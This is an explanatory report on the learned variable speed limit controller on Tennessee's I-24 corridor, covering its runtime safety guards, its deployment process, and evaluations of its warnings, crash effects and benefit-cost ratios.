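MARVEL is obviously better than that, but evidence other than the intervention rate has to show it. A low rate is still useful to know. If the guards had changed half of all decisions, the system would mostly have been a rule-based controller, and any benefit on the road would have been hard to credit to the neural network. A sudden rise in the rate could also alert staff that traffic or sensors had changed.

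### The general idea: a simple layer around a complex controller

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. They put a simpler mechanism, which they can check, around a complex controller to limit the damage it can do, instead of proving that the controller always behaves well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime assurance as a practical complement to testing and verification, particularly where a learned system can't be completely verified.

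The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally proposed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that doesn't need to be trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still rescue the system. Take a driverless train approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s. If its brakes can slow it by 1 m/s every second, its stopping distance is

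v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 1) = 200 metres

The complex controller can drive the train without restriction until it is 200 metres away (a little more in practice, to allow for reaction time), and then the brakes take over. The safe controller's region of attraction is the set of speeds and distances from which it can provably recover. A weaker proof reduces performance because the switch has to happen earlier. If engineers can prove only that the brakes achieve 0.8 m/s², they have to switch at 250 metres, and the complex controller is in control for 50 metres less.

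Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, addressed this drawback for mobile robots that follow a path. Their system has several safe controllers instead of one and works out the safe region for the current context while the robot is running. It kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

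Shielding is closely related to Simplex. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) explains that a shield monitors or corrects individual unsafe actions so that they satisfy formally stated rules. The I-24 guards resemble a shield more than Simplex because they adjust one limit at a time and leave the policy in control. A Simplex version would keep the old speed-matching algorithm ready and give it control of the signs when something looked wrong.

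A known drawback of correcting single actions is "chattering", where the output flips rapidly back and forth. Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters, which correct a controller's commands by continuous optimization, can cause it. The I-24 guards don't use optimization, but their formula could produce a similar effect. At 53 mph, with 70 at the next gantry, a policy that switches between 30 and 40 would make the sign alternate between 60 and 40.

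*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version of runtime assurance for systems with many controllers, called a Distributed Simplex Architecture. Every agent runs its own local check, and the safety of the whole system follows from how the local guarantees interact. The mask on I-24 works on the same principle. It compares each gantry with one neighbour, and together these comparisons cover the whole road. Checking each gantry only against its own maximum is not enough, because two neighbours can both respect their maximums and still break the step-down rule.

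The most important difference between I-24 and the train is that the I-24 guards can guarantee properties of the signs but not of the traffic. The brakes act on the train itself, so engineers can prove that it will stop. A speed limit acts only through drivers, and no one can prove that posting 30 mph everywhere would prevent a crash.

### What gets past every guard

A guard can enforce only properties that someone was able to write down. For example, none of the four rules compares a gantry's new limit with its previous one, so a sign could go from 30 to 70 and back in successive 30-second updates. Engineers could fix that with one more line of code. They could also extend speed matching to limits of 40, 50 and 60, which it now leaves unchanged even where traffic has stopped.

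Faulty data are harder to guard against because speed matching uses the same speed and occupancy readings as the policy. If a radar unit reports 68 mph over a standing queue, the policy will probably choose 70 mph and speed matching will allow it. Catching the error would take a second source of data, such as a camera or a neighbouring sensor.

Late warnings are harder still to prevent, because speed matching can help cause them by tying the limit to a speed that traffic no longer has. When traffic suddenly slows from 70 to 20 mph, as in the earlier example, the averaged reading is still 37 mph after a minute. Even if the policy chooses 30 mph at once, speed matching blocks it until the next reading, 90 seconds after the slowdown. At a flow of 1,850 vehicles per hour in each of four lanes, 185 vehicles pass in that time, and the lowest limit their drivers can see is 40 mph.

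In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a car passes a gantry showing 50 mph and then meets a wave moving at less than 10 mph before the next gantry. The 50 mph limit can satisfy all four rules in this situation. In their evaluation of 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, about one in nine vehicles that dropped below 30 mph between two gantries had not been shown a 30 mph limit at the first.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in self-driving cars, where runtime filters mainly check whether the next manoeuvre is safe, for instance whether it avoids a collision, rather than whether the car can still complete its trip. On I-24, the guards check whether the current row of limits is legal. Whether 50 was the right limit depends on what the driver meets in the next half mile, and the team could check that only afterwards, by comparing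 the sign logs with detailed records of traffic speeds.

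## How did the controller pass from tests on live data to control of the road?

From January 1, 2024, the learned policy ran in an open-loop test, receiving live I-24 data without affecting the signs. The test was a good way to find bugs and strange speed limits, but it couldn't show how drivers would react. On March 8, the team switched the policy on at all 67 gantries at once, without first running a smaller trial on the road. This began closed-loop operation, in which the controller's output changes the traffic that it then measures.

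### Which algorithm ran when

| Date | Event | What ran the signs |
|---|---|---|
| April to November 2021 | The project team writes the concept of operations, requirements and preliminary design | No signs yet |
| By November 2022 | The decision support software passes an acceptance test | No signs yet |
| June 20, 2023 | The signs go live | Speed-matching algorithm |
| September 17, 2023 | First release of the decision support software | Speed-matching algorithm |
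| January 1, 2024 | The learned policy starts its open-loop test | Speed-matching algorithm |
| March 8, 2024 | The learned policy takes over | Learned policy with its fixed rules |

The decision support software now runs the policy and sends its limits to the traffic management center. In the thesis *System architecture for AI-enabled corridor management*, Van Geffen (2022) reported that the software had passed its first test, user acceptance testing with the state, seven months before the signs went live. The thesis describes a framework with components for jobs such as data management, event management and logging. Passing at that point can't have shown much about how any controller would handle traffic on I-24.

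The signs were late because of material and technical delays, according to the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* page. The team had planned to develop its algorithms with data from the new roadside equipment. Castro and Barbour explain that it turned to simulation because that equipment wasn't ready.

Their dates are a little confusing. They put the first release on the morning of September 17, 2023, and count its data from September 18, but elsewhere they call the year from June 20, 2023, the first year of the software's operation. AI did not run the signs for that whole year. Castro and Barbour label the September release "rules-based", and Zhang and colleagues date the learned policy's control from March 8, 2024. Speed-matching therefore ran the signs for more than eight months, and any study that compares the years before and after June 2023 covers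 both algorithms.

The old rule also changed during this time. Zhang and colleagues mention several updates that made it respond faster, and an operator recalled that the delay before a sign activates fell from three minutes to 30 seconds. In the two and a half minutes saved, the back of a stop-and-go wave moves a quarter to half a mile, which can be the full distance between two gantries.

### Five environments and a checklist

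Every new version of the software goes through the same process, which uses five separate installations:

| Environment | Run by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Vanderbilt | Debugging with live data |
| Testing | Vanderbilt | About a month of open-loop running |
| Demo | The state | Not described, but probably acceptance testing |
| Production | The state | Controlling the signs |
| Production mirror | Vanderbilt | Monitoring the deployed version and responding quickly to disruptions |

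During the month of open-loop running, the developers watch the controller's behaviour and evaluate its performance. For user acceptance testing, they connect the new version to SmartWay CS, the traffic management center's software, and work through a checklist of responses and behaviours. A version that passes goes into production.

By December 2024, the team had taken 16 releases through this process, about one a month if all of them came after September 2023, or one every seven weeks or so if the count starts with the acceptance test in 2022. Either way, a typical version controlled the road for only about one to two times as long as its developers had tested it. Some releases refined the learned controller, while others added functions or data feeds. Zhang and colleagues don't say which releases did what, so it is hard to tell which version a given result describes.

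The pass criteria are not public either. Zhang and colleagues write that they refined the algorithm after open-loop tests until it showed "satisfying behaviors", but they give no threshold for errors, delays or software failures. They also don't publish the checklist. Its stated purpose is to ensure compatibility with SmartWay CS, but a compatible controller could still post poor speed limits.

A threshold would also have made clear how little a month can prove about rare failures. If software runs for T days without failing, and failures strike at random at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about

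3 / T failures per day

Software that has run for 30 days without a crash could still crash once every ten days on average. The learned policy ran for 67 days in tests, but the team refined the algorithm between them, so the final version may have run for far fewer.

Van Geffen names the state transportation department as the other party in the 2022 acceptance test, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Castro and Barbour name the person or office that approved the switch on March 8. Vanderbilt and the Southwest Research Institute developed the software, the consulting firm Arcadis managed the corridor's operations in the control room, and another firm, Stantec, managed the grant project.

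### What the open-loop test could show

An open-loop test is the first chance to see how the software handles a real data feed, including noise, gaps and late messages. It also exposes strange outputs, which experienced people can spot quickly. In the early control room trial, operators gave up on the controller within ten minutes.

The late signs made this test more informative. Because the team had trained the policy entirely in simulation, every live reading came from a source outside its training data. A policy trained on I-24 recordings would have faced an easier test, since the live traffic would have resembled its training data. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) recommends that future projects wait for working sensors and reliable data before they develop a model.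 This is good advice, but such projects will need to keep some of the data out of training to test the model on data it has not seen.

Open-loop data can also show how quickly a controller reacts to a crash. Zhang and colleagues marked 546 cases of unusual congestion in plots of traffic speed from January 1 to June 20, 2024, 337 of which also appeared in the traffic management center's records. They measured the policy's response time across the whole period, although it controlled the signs for only part of it. That is reasonable for the first reaction, since a crash blocks the road whatever the signs show, but less so for anything that happens after drivers have had time to respond to the lower limits.

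### What it couldn't show

Suppose that speed at a sensor dips by d mph for some outside reason. The controller lowers the limit by h mph for each mph of the dip, and drivers slow by g mph for each mph that the limit falls. The sensor then records a further dip of g × h × d, to which the controller responds in turn. If g × h is less than 1, the total dip is

d + ghd + (gh)²d + … = d / (1 − gh)

For a dip of 5 mph and a controller with h = 1, this gives:

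| Drivers' response (g) | Total dip (mph) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 25 |

This is only a rough picture, because real limits move in steps of 10 mph and drivers take time to respond. But an open-loop test always corresponds to the first row, and it can measure h but not g. The same controller could be harmless on a road where few drivers obey the limit and cause a slowdown on a road where most do.

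The Dutch engineers had a similar problem on the A12, where their first settings caused new jams that simulation hadn't predicted. On I-24, Gu and Han compared congestion in the year before the signs went live with the year after. In the afternoon, heavy congestion near Nashville started about 30 minutes earlier and lasted about 30 minutes longer. In the morning, it started about 20 minutes earlier, and on one stretch the queue lasted about an hour longer. They suspect the signs' cautious settings caused this. Traffic also grew, by 10.3% towards Nashville, which could explain much of the change. The old rule also ran the signs for most of the second year. Still, no open-loop test could have revealed this kind of effect.

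Before March 8, nobody had observed real drivers responding to the learned policy. The simulator ran the policy in a closed loop, but with artificial drivers. The open-loop test used real traffic, but those drivers were responding to the old rule's limits.

The old rule's months on the road could have partly filled this gap, because the team already knew how drivers behaved wherever the policy would have posted the same limit as the rule. A comparison of how often the two limits matched during the open-loop test, and where they differed, would have shown how much of the policy's behaviour was new to drivers. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison for January to March.

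### Was a smaller first step possible?

The state had already switched on all the signs at once in June 2023, with a team whose only job, according to NewsChannel 5, was to monitor the corridor. It introduced the system in stages, so drivers got used to the signs under a simple rule before the policy arrived. But the policy itself went straight from controlling no gantries to controlling 67.

A partial release looks technically simple. The policy needs only local sensor readings and the limit at the next gantry downstream, whichever program sets that limit. The team could have run the policy on a block of gantries and kept the old rule on the rest.

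The obvious place for a limited trial was the 4.2-mile stretch covered by I-24 MOTION, a set of 276 cameras that track individual vehicles. That stretch has seven westbound gantries. For a few weeks, the team could have run the policy on those seven, kept the old rule on the other 60, and watched real drivers respond in far more detail than radar allows.

Other options were to start with one direction of travel, or to run the policy only in quiet hours at first. Having operators approve every limit, as in Edmonton, would not have worked, because with 67 gantries updating every 30 seconds they would have had to review 134 limits a minute. They could perhaps have approved only the limits that differed from the old rule's.

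There are arguments against a partial release. A four-mile block is short, so gantries still using the old rule would give most of the warning for a queue near its upstream end. Running two controllers side by side also adds software that can fail. A full switch was also less risky than it sounds, because fixed rules restricted what the policy could post and drivers could ignore an unreasonable limit.

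Castro and Barbour say the state did not want to deprive the public of the system's potential benefits once it was live, which ruled out turning it off to collect data. This is a fair reason to keep the signs on, but it doesn't rule out a partial release, since drivers would still have received warnings from one controller or the other. Neither Castro and Barbour nor Zhang and colleagues explain why the team chose to switch everything at once.

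### What operators can see and change

Van Geffen's thesis describes software that makes suggestions to a human operator. The deployed system, SmartWay CS, instead posts each speed limit that passes its check without waiting for an operator's approval. Operators still receive suggestions for other measures, such as new traffic signal timings on nearby roads.

Operators watch the corridor on cameras and on a screen that shows the state of every sign. The only speed limit override that Zhang and colleagues describe is a custom maximum, for roadworks and similar events. An operator can use it to lower a 70 mph limit shown above a standing queue, but not to raise a sign stuck at 30 mph on an empty road. SmartWay CS may well offer other ways to raise a limit.

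Operators also use the signs to find crashes, though that wasn't the signs' main purpose. When limits drop at an unusual time or place, staff point a nearby camera at the spot. One operator told the state's interviewer that the team often spots incidents before the police get a call. Another had set the screen to show only the signs that had been triggered. Castro and Barbour report that the share of crashes the center logs rose by 7% from the year before.

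This makes the operators faster but less independent as a check on the controller. If they look where the signs have changed, they will notice a false warning quickly but may never look where a sign wrongly stayed at 70. Over about five months, the center's database contained only 56% of the crashes that the I-24 MOTION cameras detected. A new release that changes when the signs activate also changes how the staff find crashes, so the acceptance checklist ought to cover this use of the signs too.

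### One operator's opinion

The operator interviews contain almost nothing about the learned policy. Four of the five staff members invited responded, and all four discussed the summer of 2023, when the old rule ran the signs. Their feedback was positive, and Castro and Barbour present it as a success.

Only one of them, a morning shift operator, answered the questions about the decision support software. The operator rated its suggestions five out of five and praised how quickly it lowered the limits. However, the questions covered September 17, 2023, to March 8, 2024, a period that ended on the day the policy took over. The second round of interviews took place in April 2024, so the operator may have confused the periods before and after the change, but nobody asked about the policy directly.

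This operator remarked that the software routinely gives the expected response. Castro and Barbour conclude from the remark that staff modify or ignore only a low percentage of suggestions. A count of overrides would have been much better evidence.

### When sensors or links fail

The decision support software fills in missing sensor values by interpolation, which works well when traffic changes gradually but not at the back of a queue. If the sensors on either side of a dead one read 66 and 18 mph, interpolation gives 42 mph, but traffic at the dead sensor may be flowing freely or standing still.

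Zhang and colleagues don't describe what the signs show if the software stops or loses its connection to SmartWay CS. Each obvious choice has a drawback:

- Keeping the last limits is fine for a minute or two, but after that drivers may see 70 mph before a new queue, or 30 mph long after an old one has cleared.
- Returning every sign to its maximum removes all warnings at once, possibly in the middle of rush hour.
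- Switching to the old rule keeps the warnings, but only if the rule runs on separate software and still receives sensor data.

The third option, using the old rule as a backup, was probably feasible, because in June 2024 the rule was still running in open loop next to the policy so that the team could compare them. Zhang and colleagues don't mention using it this way.

The number of decisions hints at how often something was missing. At one limit per gantry every 30 seconds, the system should produce 192,960 decisions a day, or 35.5 million between March 8 and September 8, 2024. Zhang and colleagues analysed 34.0 million, which is 4% fewer and equivalent to about seven and a half days of operation. Outages could explain the difference, but so could restarts for new releases or gaps in the logs. Virginia's researchers published their outage hours, and the same figure for I-24 would be useful.

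### The risks the state names

Castro and Barbour list three risks: excessive complexity, human biases and oscillation. The first two are mainly risks to the evaluation. They consider complexity a risk because weather, driver behaviour and chance make it hard to credit a benefit to any one part of the system. They consider human biases a risk because people who depend on a good result may influence it, and they warn that "human agendas will be present".

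That warning applies to their own report. Stantec both managed and evaluated the project, and Daniel Work, one of the controller's developers, did the quality check on a draft. This makes outside evaluation more valuable, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. Gu and Han, who evaluated the corridor from outside, found that consultants and contractors hold much of the operational data and that researchers can get it only indirectly.

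Oscillation is also a risk on the road. Castro and Barbour describe a system that sends drivers to a quieter parallel road, then sends them back when that road fills up. On an earlier project on Long Island, New York, this was so severe that engineers had to correct it before the evaluation could continue. Castro and Barbour want the I-24 software to dampen such swings, partly so that operators don't get opposite advice two minutes apart. Speed limits could oscillate too, if drivers slow down for a low limit, the controller raises the limit once the road clears, and the faster traffic then runs into the next jam. This again depends on how drivers react, so the open-loop test couldn't rule it out.

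The list leaves out the failures an operator would probably worry about first, such as a wrong limit, a broken link or a bad software release. Castro and Barbour do mention uncalibrated devices and mistaken user input, but as threats to data accuracy.

### Does the policy keep learning?

Castro and Barbour describe a system that is still learning, while its developers describe a policy trained in simulation. The two accounts conflict only if "learning" means that the network updates its own weights on the road, and Castro and Barbour probably don't mean that. They also say that the system "was learning" in the summer of 2023, before its first release. The old rule ran the signs then, so the learned policy couldn't have been adjusting itself by controlling the road. "Learning" there more likely refers to collecting data that the developers then used. Their report also covers more than speed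 limits, and describes a future system that will study how operators choose detours and improve its response plans over time.

The release process also includes a month of testing, which makes sense only if the version that goes into production is the one the developers tested. The policy therefore probably stays fixed between releases while the people who work with it learn from the data. Some of the 16 releases may have included a retrained network, but Zhang and colleagues don't say so.

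The two kinds of policy need different approval. If the policy is frozen, an agency can approve one particular file. Before replacing it, the developers can run both versions on the same recorded month of about 5.8 million decisions and look at every case where the outputs differ. If the new version changes 0.1% of the limits, engineers have about 5,800 cases to review and can start with those close to a queue. This replay is still an open-loop test, so a version that changes many limits would also need a cautious start on the road.

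If a policy updates itself every day, its approved version is out of date within a day, so the agency has to approve the procedure that makes the changes. It could require an automatic test before each update, a limit on how much the outputs may change, and a quick way to restore an earlier version. The limit has to apply to the total change since the last version that people approved, because even small daily changes can accumulate. At 0.1% a day, they could add up to 36.5% of all decisions in a year without any single update looking suspicious.

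If the policy learned on the road, it would also have to try out possibly wrong speed limits on real drivers, which training in simulation avoided.

A frozen policy avoids this, but its approval can become outdated too. Traffic grows, technicians recalibrate sensors, and drivers get used to the signs or learn to ignore them. Gu and Han recommend that the state keep monitoring performance and adjust its strategy as drivers adapt. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Castro and Barbour mention a date or condition that would require the state to retest an unchanged policy.

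## Did the learned controller do better on the road, and did the road become safer?

The learned policy warned drivers of slow traffic more reliably than the old rule would have, and it reacted faster to sudden jams. Nobody knows yet whether it prevents more crashes than the rule. Rear-end crashes on I-24 have probably fallen since the signs went live in June 2023, but peak-hour delay has grown. Three teams have evaluated the corridor, and their main results all combine months under the rule with months under the policy.

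### Which controller gave better warnings?

Zhang and colleagues compared the two controllers on two rates:

successful warning rate = successful warnings / situations that call for a warning

false warning rate = false warnings / all warnings

Under the strict definitions given earlier, only a 30 mph sign counts as a warning, and every vehicle that drops below 30 mph before the next gantry should have seen one. Both rates are necessary because a controller that always showed 30 mph would never miss a queue.

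The data come from the seven westbound gantries that the I-24 MOTION cameras cover, between 6 and 10 a.m. on 15 weekdays in June 2024. The team turned the camera recordings into a map of speeds for each lane, with a value for every 4 seconds and every 0.02 miles (about 100 feet). It then sent a virtual vehicle through the map every 15 seconds in each lane, for a total of about 57,600 vehicles, and looked up the speed limit at each gantry as the vehicle passed.

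On those mornings the policy ran the signs, while the rule ran in open loop. The team also varied the data, which gave five experiments:

| Controller | Data fed to the controller | Data used for scoring | Successful warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Policy | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Policy | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
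| Policy | Cameras, lane by lane | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The second and third rows compare the policy and the rule directly. Of every 1,000 vehicles about to meet traffic slower than 30 mph, the policy showed a 30 mph sign to 886, and the rule would have shown one to 744. Zhang and colleagues call this a 14% improvement, by which they mean 14 percentage points. The difference looks larger when measured by missed warnings, since the policy missed 114 vehicles and the rule would have missed 256, which is a 55% reduction.

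About one warning in 60 was false under both the policy and the rule, and the difference between them is too small to matter. In each lane, the policy's false warning rate was equal to the rule's or slightly higher. The four lanes average about 1.7% for the policy and 1.6% for the rule, the reverse of the overall figures. The two overall figures for this experiment may have been swapped, since in the other three experiments the overall figure matches the lane average.

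The first row shows how much a test can overstate a controller's success rate when both rely on the same sensors. Radar readings are averaged over 90 seconds and all lanes, which hides brief slowdowns. The controller can't respond to slowdowns that don't appear in its data, and a test based on the same data can't detect that it missed them. The camera data revealed enough of these slowdowns to lower the success rate by more than nine points. The false warning rate also fell, from 8.0% to 1.6%, presumably because many warnings that looked false on radar did precede a brief slowdown.

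The policy would also miss fewer warnings with better input data. With camera data averaged over the lanes, it missed 6.0% of warnings instead of 11.4%, so nearly half of its misses seem to come from the radar feed rather than the network. But the team calculated the limits in the last two rows afterwards, so no driver saw them.

### Was the comparison fair to the rule?

The learned controller mostly did better on the road, but the measure favours it. In training, it lost reward for showing anything but 30 mph when traffic moved at 35 mph or less, which is almost what the measure counts as a miss. The rule was designed instead to show a speed that matches nearby traffic.

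An agency that wants 30 mph signs before every jam can reasonably train for that, but the measure treats a sign showing 40 and a sign showing 70 as equally bad. If the rule usually showed 40 when it didn't show 30, drivers still had some warning, and the practical gap between the controllers is smaller than 14 points. Zhang and colleagues don't report which limits the two controllers showed in those cases. A graded score, such as the difference between the posted limit and the lowest speed the driver then encountered, would measure the practical gap using data the team already has.

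The open-loop setup may also have favoured the policy a little. A 30 mph sign can slow traffic to just below 30 mph when it would otherwise have stayed just above. The policy then scores a success for a slowdown it helped cause, and the rule scores a miss if it would have shown 40. This effect is probably small because few drivers obeyed the signs.

The speed-matching guard, by contrast, put the policy at a disadvantage. At a reading such as 33 mph, it blocks the policy from posting 30, while the rule rounds the reading down to 30. The policy still did better, which makes the result more convincing. Its lead was also about 14 points in each of the four lanes.

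The result comes from seven gantries in one direction on 15 mornings, and how far it extends beyond them remains uncertain. In the state's final report, Castro and Barbour repeat the 88% among figures for the system's first year, from June 2023 to June 2024. The rule ran the signs for most of that year, and its score was 74%.

### Reaction to sudden jams

The policy also responded faster than the rule to unusual congestion, the kind that follows a crash or a breakdown. Zhang and colleagues report that it responded an average of less than a minute after the jam began (standard deviation 1.14 minutes), while the rule took an average of 2.15 minutes (standard deviation 1.83). The traffic management center's records of such events began more than nine minutes after the congestion started.

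The team describes the policy as 75% faster than the rule, which implies a delay of about 32 seconds for the policy and about 1.6 minutes longer for the rule. At 1,850 vehicles per hour in each of four lanes, about 200 more vehicles pass a gantry in that extra time.

The percentage is less certain than the difference in minutes. The developers marked the start of each jam by hand on plots of radar readings that arrive every 30 seconds. If they marked every start half a minute late, the true delays would be about 1.0 and 2.7 minutes. The difference would still be 1.6 minutes, but the reduction would be 61%.

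Part of the rule's delay also comes from its built-in wait before a sign activates. Engineers could probably have shortened that wait further by accepting more false warnings. A fairer comparison would tune the rule to give false warnings at the same rate as the policy, then compare their delays.

### Where does the 26% come from?

The developers' best-known safety claim is that the signs reduced the crash rate by 26%. The data behind it compare the year before June 20, 2023, with the year after:

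| Crashes per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active (showing less than the maximum) | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

Zhang and colleagues never derive the 26%, but it is almost certainly the sum of 14 and 12. The reasoning would be that signs showing the normal limit can't prevent crashes, so the 12% rise shows what would have happened without them. If so, the usual calculation divides one ratio by the other:

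1 − (15.8 / 18.4) / (26.5 / 23.6) = 0.24

That is a 24% reduction relative to the trend. The larger problem is that a reader who sees "26%" will think about a quarter of the crashes disappeared, when the monthly total hardly changed. Because traffic grew by 6.6%, crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%.

The larger problem is how the team separated crashes that happened while the signs were active from those that happened while they were inactive. No signs existed in the first year, so the team ran old radar data through the control software to work out when signs would have been active. Gu and Han, who evaluated the corridor for the University of Tennessee, found that the old radar units often reported speeds that were much too high or too low, particularly near Nashville and Murfreesboro. Technicians began replacing them in March 2023. The team therefore classified most of the "before" crashes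 using data from worse sensors than it used for the "after" crashes.

Between the two years, active crashes fell by 2.6 a month and inactive crashes rose by 2.9. A change in how crashes were sorted into these two groups could produce this pattern without any change in safety, though there is no direct evidence that this happened. The developers' interpretation also has some support from other roads. Castro and Barbour report that total crashes rose by about 19% on I-65 south of Nashville and by about 9% on I-40 east of the city in the same period.

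The count is also incomplete. It includes only crashes that left visible congestion on the radar plots and appeared in the traffic management center's records. About 500 crashes a year meet both conditions, while the state's crash database has about 1,800 for a slightly longer stretch.

### Rear-end crashes compared with other roads

Gu and Han made the most careful attempt to estimate what would have happened without the signs. They used two years on each side of the launch and three comparison roads near Nashville: I-40 east and west of the city and I-65 south of it. Their model treats the number of crashes at each site as random around an expected value, which depends on traffic and on the year:

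ln(expected crashes) = β₀ + β₁ × traffic + β₄ × year

A separate factor for each site accounts for lasting differences between sites, such as a bad interchange. This method also reduces the effect of regression to the mean, the tendency of a road with an unusually bad year to improve afterwards even if nothing is done.

These are the Gu and Han results for two years with the signs:

| Crash type | Two years before | Predicted without signs | Observed with signs | Reported reduction |
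|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 6 | 2.9 | 7 | None |
| Serious injury | 32 | 29.3 | 34 | 18.1% |
| Minor injury | 487 | 451.8 | 405 | 10.4% |
| Possible injury | 290 | 260.7 | 215 | 17.5% |
| Property damage only | 1,935 | 1,734.3 | 1,669 | 3.8% |
| Rear-end (all severities) | 1,341 | 1,314.3 | 1,130 | 14.0% |
| Sideswipe (all severities) | 674 | 570.5 | 552 | 3.2% |

The rear-end result is the best evidence that the signs help. A count of about 1,300 typically varies by its square root, or 36, and the shortfall of 184 is five times that. Including the prediction's uncertainty, which Gu and Han don't publish, would make that multiple smaller. But the pattern makes sense, because queue warnings should mainly prevent rear-end crashes, and crashes that were neither rear-end nor sideswipe came out slightly above the prediction.

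The serious-injury row contains an error. It lists 34 observed crashes against 29.3 predicted, which is 16% above the prediction, not 18.1% below it as reported. The reported reduction would be right if the observed number were 24, so 34 may be a typo. The benefit-cost calculation depends on which number is correct.

Another of Gu and Han's tables lists 2,970 crashes of all kinds on the corridor in the two years before the launch and 3,046 in the two years after, a rise of 3%. But the crashes in the table above add up to 2,750 before and 2,330 after, a fall of 15%. The other table may cover a longer stretch of road, but then crashes on the extra miles would have had to rise from 220 to 716. Gu and Han warn that nobody has reconciled Tennessee's crash databases.

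### Why is one benefit-cost ratio 4.98 and the other 1.13?

Both evaluations calculated how much the corridor returns for each dollar spent, and they disagree by a factor of four.

| | State | University of Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Annual benefit from fewer crashes | $29.8 million | $10.7 million |
| Annual benefit from less delay | $1.6 million | Left out |
| Fatal crashes | One prevented per year, worth $13.2 million | Left out |
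| Capital cost | $74.5 million | $59.8 million |
| Annual running cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Assumed lifetime | 15 years | 10 years |
| Discount rate | 3.1% | 7% |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 4.98 | 1.13 |

The lifetime and the discount rate explain part of the gap. A benefit of one dollar a year is worth $12.22 over the life of the project under the state's assumptions, and about $7.02 under the university's. With the state's lifetime, discount rate and treatment of running costs, the university's ratio would rise to about 2.0.

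Most of the rest comes from the estimated crash benefit, particularly from what each team thought would have happened without the signs. Castro and Barbour took the percentage change on I-24 and subtracted the change on I-65 and I-40, where total crashes had risen by 13%. Minor-injury crashes on I-24 fell from 321 to 301 a year, but they credited the system with preventing 76 a year. Of those, 20 come from the fall on I-24 and 56 from the rise on the comparison roads.

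By contrast, the predictions from Gu and Han's model add up to a 10% drop in crashes on I-24 without the signs. The two teams used different years and partly different comparison roads, and the state's baseline included 2021, when the pandemic still affected traffic. Even so, a benefit estimate can't be very solid if it's unclear whether crashes would have risen or fallen without the signs.

Both ratios also depend on a few severe crashes. The one death the state counts as prevented accounts for 44% of its crash benefit. I-24 had 22 fatal crashes in the two and a half years before, or 8.8 a year, and 8 in the year after. Castro and Barbour rounded 8.8 to 9 and, on the comparison roads, 7.2 to 7 before calculating the changes. Without that rounding, the benefit falls from $13.2 million to about $7.3 million a year. Leaving out fatal crashes, as the university's calculation does, lowers the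 state's ratio from 4.98 to about 2.8.

The university's benefit-cost ratio is sensitive to the serious-injury error. Gu and Han counted 5.3 prevented serious-injury crashes, worth $3.9 million over two years. If the observed number was really 34, the signs instead coincided with 4.7 additional serious-injury crashes. Correcting for this would lower the annual benefit from $10.7 million to $7.1 million and the ratio to 0.75, making the project a net loss.

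Both ratios cover the signs, sensors and other equipment on the corridor, not the learned policy. The state's whole decision support system accounts for only $5.8 million of the $74.5 million. An agency that already has signs and a working rule would need to know the extra cost and benefit of replacing the rule, and nobody has estimated either.

### Did secondary crashes fall?

Secondary crashes probably fell, but by much less than half. Zhang and colleagues report that they halved, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. Gu and Han count a crash as secondary if it happens within two miles of an earlier crash and before crews have cleared it. By that definition, secondary crashes fell 20% between the same two years, from 97 to 78.

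The university's count fell from 213 in the two years before the signs went live to 174 in the two years after. The table correctly shows this as an 18.3% reduction, but the text and the summary give 13.8%. The summary also says the share of crashes that were secondary fell from 7.72% to 6.61%, but those are the figures for each of the two years before the signs went live. The correct comparison is about 7.2% before and 5.7% after.

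The longer series weakens the case further. From July 2020 to June 2025, the yearly counts of secondary crashes were 158, 116, 97, 78 and 96, with the signs operating in the last two years. The counts were already falling before the signs were switched on, and the count in the second year with signs was almost the same as in the last year without them. On Virginia's Interstate 95, secondary crashes rose after the launch.

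### Longer delays and uncertain compliance

Gu and Han found that peak-hour delay per mile rose by 9.8% eastbound (from 1.02 to 1.11 minutes) and by 41.4% westbound (from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes). On the morning drive into Nashville, delay grew along most of the queue but shrank at its tail, between Waldron Road and Sam Ridley Parkway.

The state's evaluation describes travel times as almost unchanged, but Castro and Barbour found that westbound trips took 7% longer than the baseline in the months under the policy, compared with 2% to 3% longer in the earlier phases. Both can be true, because the state's average speeds of about 62 mph evidently include many hours of free-flowing traffic, which dilute a change at rush hour.

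More traffic explains at least some of this. The 10.3% growth that Gu and Han report towards Nashville looks too high, since their table shows daily mileage rising from 1.37 to 1.45 million, or 5.8%. But even a few percent more traffic can add a lot of delay on a road close to capacity. Delay was also growing before the signs. The average westbound peak trip took 26.1 minutes in the year from July 2021 and 29.7 in the next. It took 32.5 minutes in the first year with signs and 31.4 in the second.

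Gu and Han read this as a sign that the system has curbed the growth in travel times. The second year was also the first full year under the policy, so the policy may explain part of the improvement. The end of traffic's return to normal after the pandemic could equally explain it, and one good year isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

Gu and Han left delay out of the benefit-cost ratio because they found no savings, but added delay is a cost. They estimate that total delay rose by 3.9 million vehicle-hours between the year before the launch and the year after. At the $24 an hour they assign to a passenger's time, even a tenth of that increase would cost about $9.5 million a year, nearly as much as the prevented crashes would have cost. Their own delay costs work out to only about $2 per hour of delay, which doesn't fit the values of time they say they used.

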